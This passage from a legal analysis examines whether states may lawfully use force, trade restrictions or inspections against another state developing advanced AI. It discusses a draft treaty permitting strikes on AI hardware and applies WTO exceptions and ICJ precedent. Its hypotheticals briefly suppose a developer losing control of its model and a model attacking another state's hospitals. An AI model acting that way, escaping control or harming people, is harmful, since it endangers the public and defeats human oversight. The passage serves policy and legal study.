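Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state. Without Security Council authorisation, the main exception is self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act just before an attack. The traditional test comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American waters in 1837. It requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

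Bombing a data centre in C would not meet this test. Training a model is not an attack, and an accident probably would not be one either. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice asked whether Iran had specifically aimed its alleged attacks at the United States, and C's developer does not intend to lose control of its model. The nearest precedent is Israel's destruction of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. Israel said it was preventing a future nuclear attack, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council did not condemn the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but the United States can veto any resolution against itself, so the lack of condemnation does not show that the strikes were lawful.

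*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would nonetheless let its parties use force against states outside the treaty. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It resembles the draft by Scher and colleagues, but its governing council would have 15 members and could approve an inspection by majority vote. Article XII claims that self-defence under the Charter "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. A party with "credible evidence" that any state is developing superintelligence, or is about to, could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

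The draft sets real limits on Protective Actions, which must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party taking action must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the action to change C's government or take C's territory. But the governing council would review the action only after it had begun.

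The draft's definitions weaken those limits. Like the draft by Scher and colleagues, it treats unauthorised training above a computing ceiling as an attempt to create superintelligence, so a party could claim credible evidence against C just by measuring how much computing power C's developer used. A state that left the treaty would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters during a 12-month notice period, and could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

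The parties cannot create a right to attack C by agreeing among themselves. Their promise not to call such an action aggression would not bind C, and if the clause conflicted with the Charter, the Charter would prevail under Article 103. The clause could also void the whole treaty, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, and Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not allow the parties to save the rest by removing the offending clause. A court might avoid that result by reading Article XII as allowing only what the Charter already permits, but the clause would then give the parties no new right to act against C.

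The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and call their text illustrative. They argue that any outsider's superintelligence would be as dangerous as "a mass thermonuclear exchange", so a state that waited for an attack would have no chance to defend itself. If they are right about the danger, this is a serious argument for changing the law or for the Security Council to authorise action, but it doesn't make a disputed forecast grounds for self-defence under present law. Using force against C would also risk catastrophe if C had nuclear weapons.

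### Conditions on market access

B could also exclude C's models from its market. President Macron's Bridgetown proposal, also reported by dpa-AFX, would do this to companies that reject the principles of the Paris Declaration. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué on the declaration set no timetable and no sanctions for breaking the commitments. Market exclusion would be such a sanction. Anthony Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

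To sell in B, C's developer would have to submit its model for testing and disclose the results. C's government could forbid this, but the developer would then be unable to sell there. If C is a WTO member, it could also file a complaint with the organization. Whether B had broken a WTO rule would depend partly on which services B had promised to open to foreign suppliers.

B would probably do best to rely on the general exception for protecting life and health. In the most useful precedent, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets designed to let sea turtles escape. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban because the United States had applied it rigidly and had negotiated seriously with only some of the exporting countries. It upheld a more flexible version in 2001. A government can therefore sometimes make imports depend on how producers work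 abroad, which matters for AI because the danger may lie in how a developer trains and secures its model. B would have to hold its own and A's developers to the same standard, accept different safeguards that work equally well, and try to negotiate with C first.

The WTO's security exception looks more generous, since it covers action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Most other uses of the exception require a connection to nuclear material or military supplies, so B would probably have to act "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russian limits on goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia argued that no panel could review its decision. The panel disagreed and divided the question:

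1. The panel decides for itself whether an emergency exists, such as armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability in or around a state.
2. The member decides what its essential security interests are, but must do so in good faith and explain them well enough.
3. The measure must be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests.

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were clearly an emergency. In 2022, another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium because the global steel surplus was not a grave enough emergency in international relations. The United States appealed, but the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

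On this reasoning, the possibility that AI will cause a catastrophe is not an emergency in international relations, but a severe attack by C's model on B's hospitals, followed by C's refusal to help, might become one. A Security Council decision would remove most of the difficulty, because a separate part of the exception protects action members take under their Charter obligations to maintain peace.

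Market pressure works only on a developer that needs customers. If C's government paid for the model and wanted it for military use, B's market rules would not affect it. The parties could still withhold chips, much as the ozone treaties limited trade with outsiders, but that would not work against a state that could make its own.

### The danger of abuse

Powerful states can misuse claims of emergency. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies invaded the following month, relying mainly on earlier Council resolutions for legal authority. They found no stockpiles. An accusation about a secret AI model would be at least as hard for outsiders to check. A's government might sincerely fear C's developer and also want to protect its own developer's lead, the motive Fu Cong attributed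 to major powers.

The International Court of Justice made a similar point in *Corfu Channel* when it rejected Britain's claim that it could enter Albanian waters to secure evidence. The Court said such a right would by its nature "be reserved for the most powerful States". The same objection applies to inspecting data centres without consent, because the United States or China could send a fleet to B, which could hardly do the same to either of them.

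Advocates of action can reply that a strict consent rule also favours the powerful. It lets a country with a frontier developer expose everyone else to a risk they did not accept, and leaves small states without a remedy. Strong states may also act regardless of the law, and conditions such as necessity and proportionality at least give others a standard for judging them.

The reply is persuasive for measures that someone other than the accuser can review. A WTO panel can examine whether B treats foreign and domestic models alike, and a Security Council resolution needs nine votes. The reply is much weaker for the use of force, because nobody can undo a mistaken strike and the accuser would judge its own evidence first under the *Tentative Draft*. Parties that wanted C to take their concerns seriously could send the evidence to an independent scientific panel before acting, set an end date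 for any sanctions and offer to lift them if C admitted neutral evaluators. They would also have to let the same evaluators test the developer in A.
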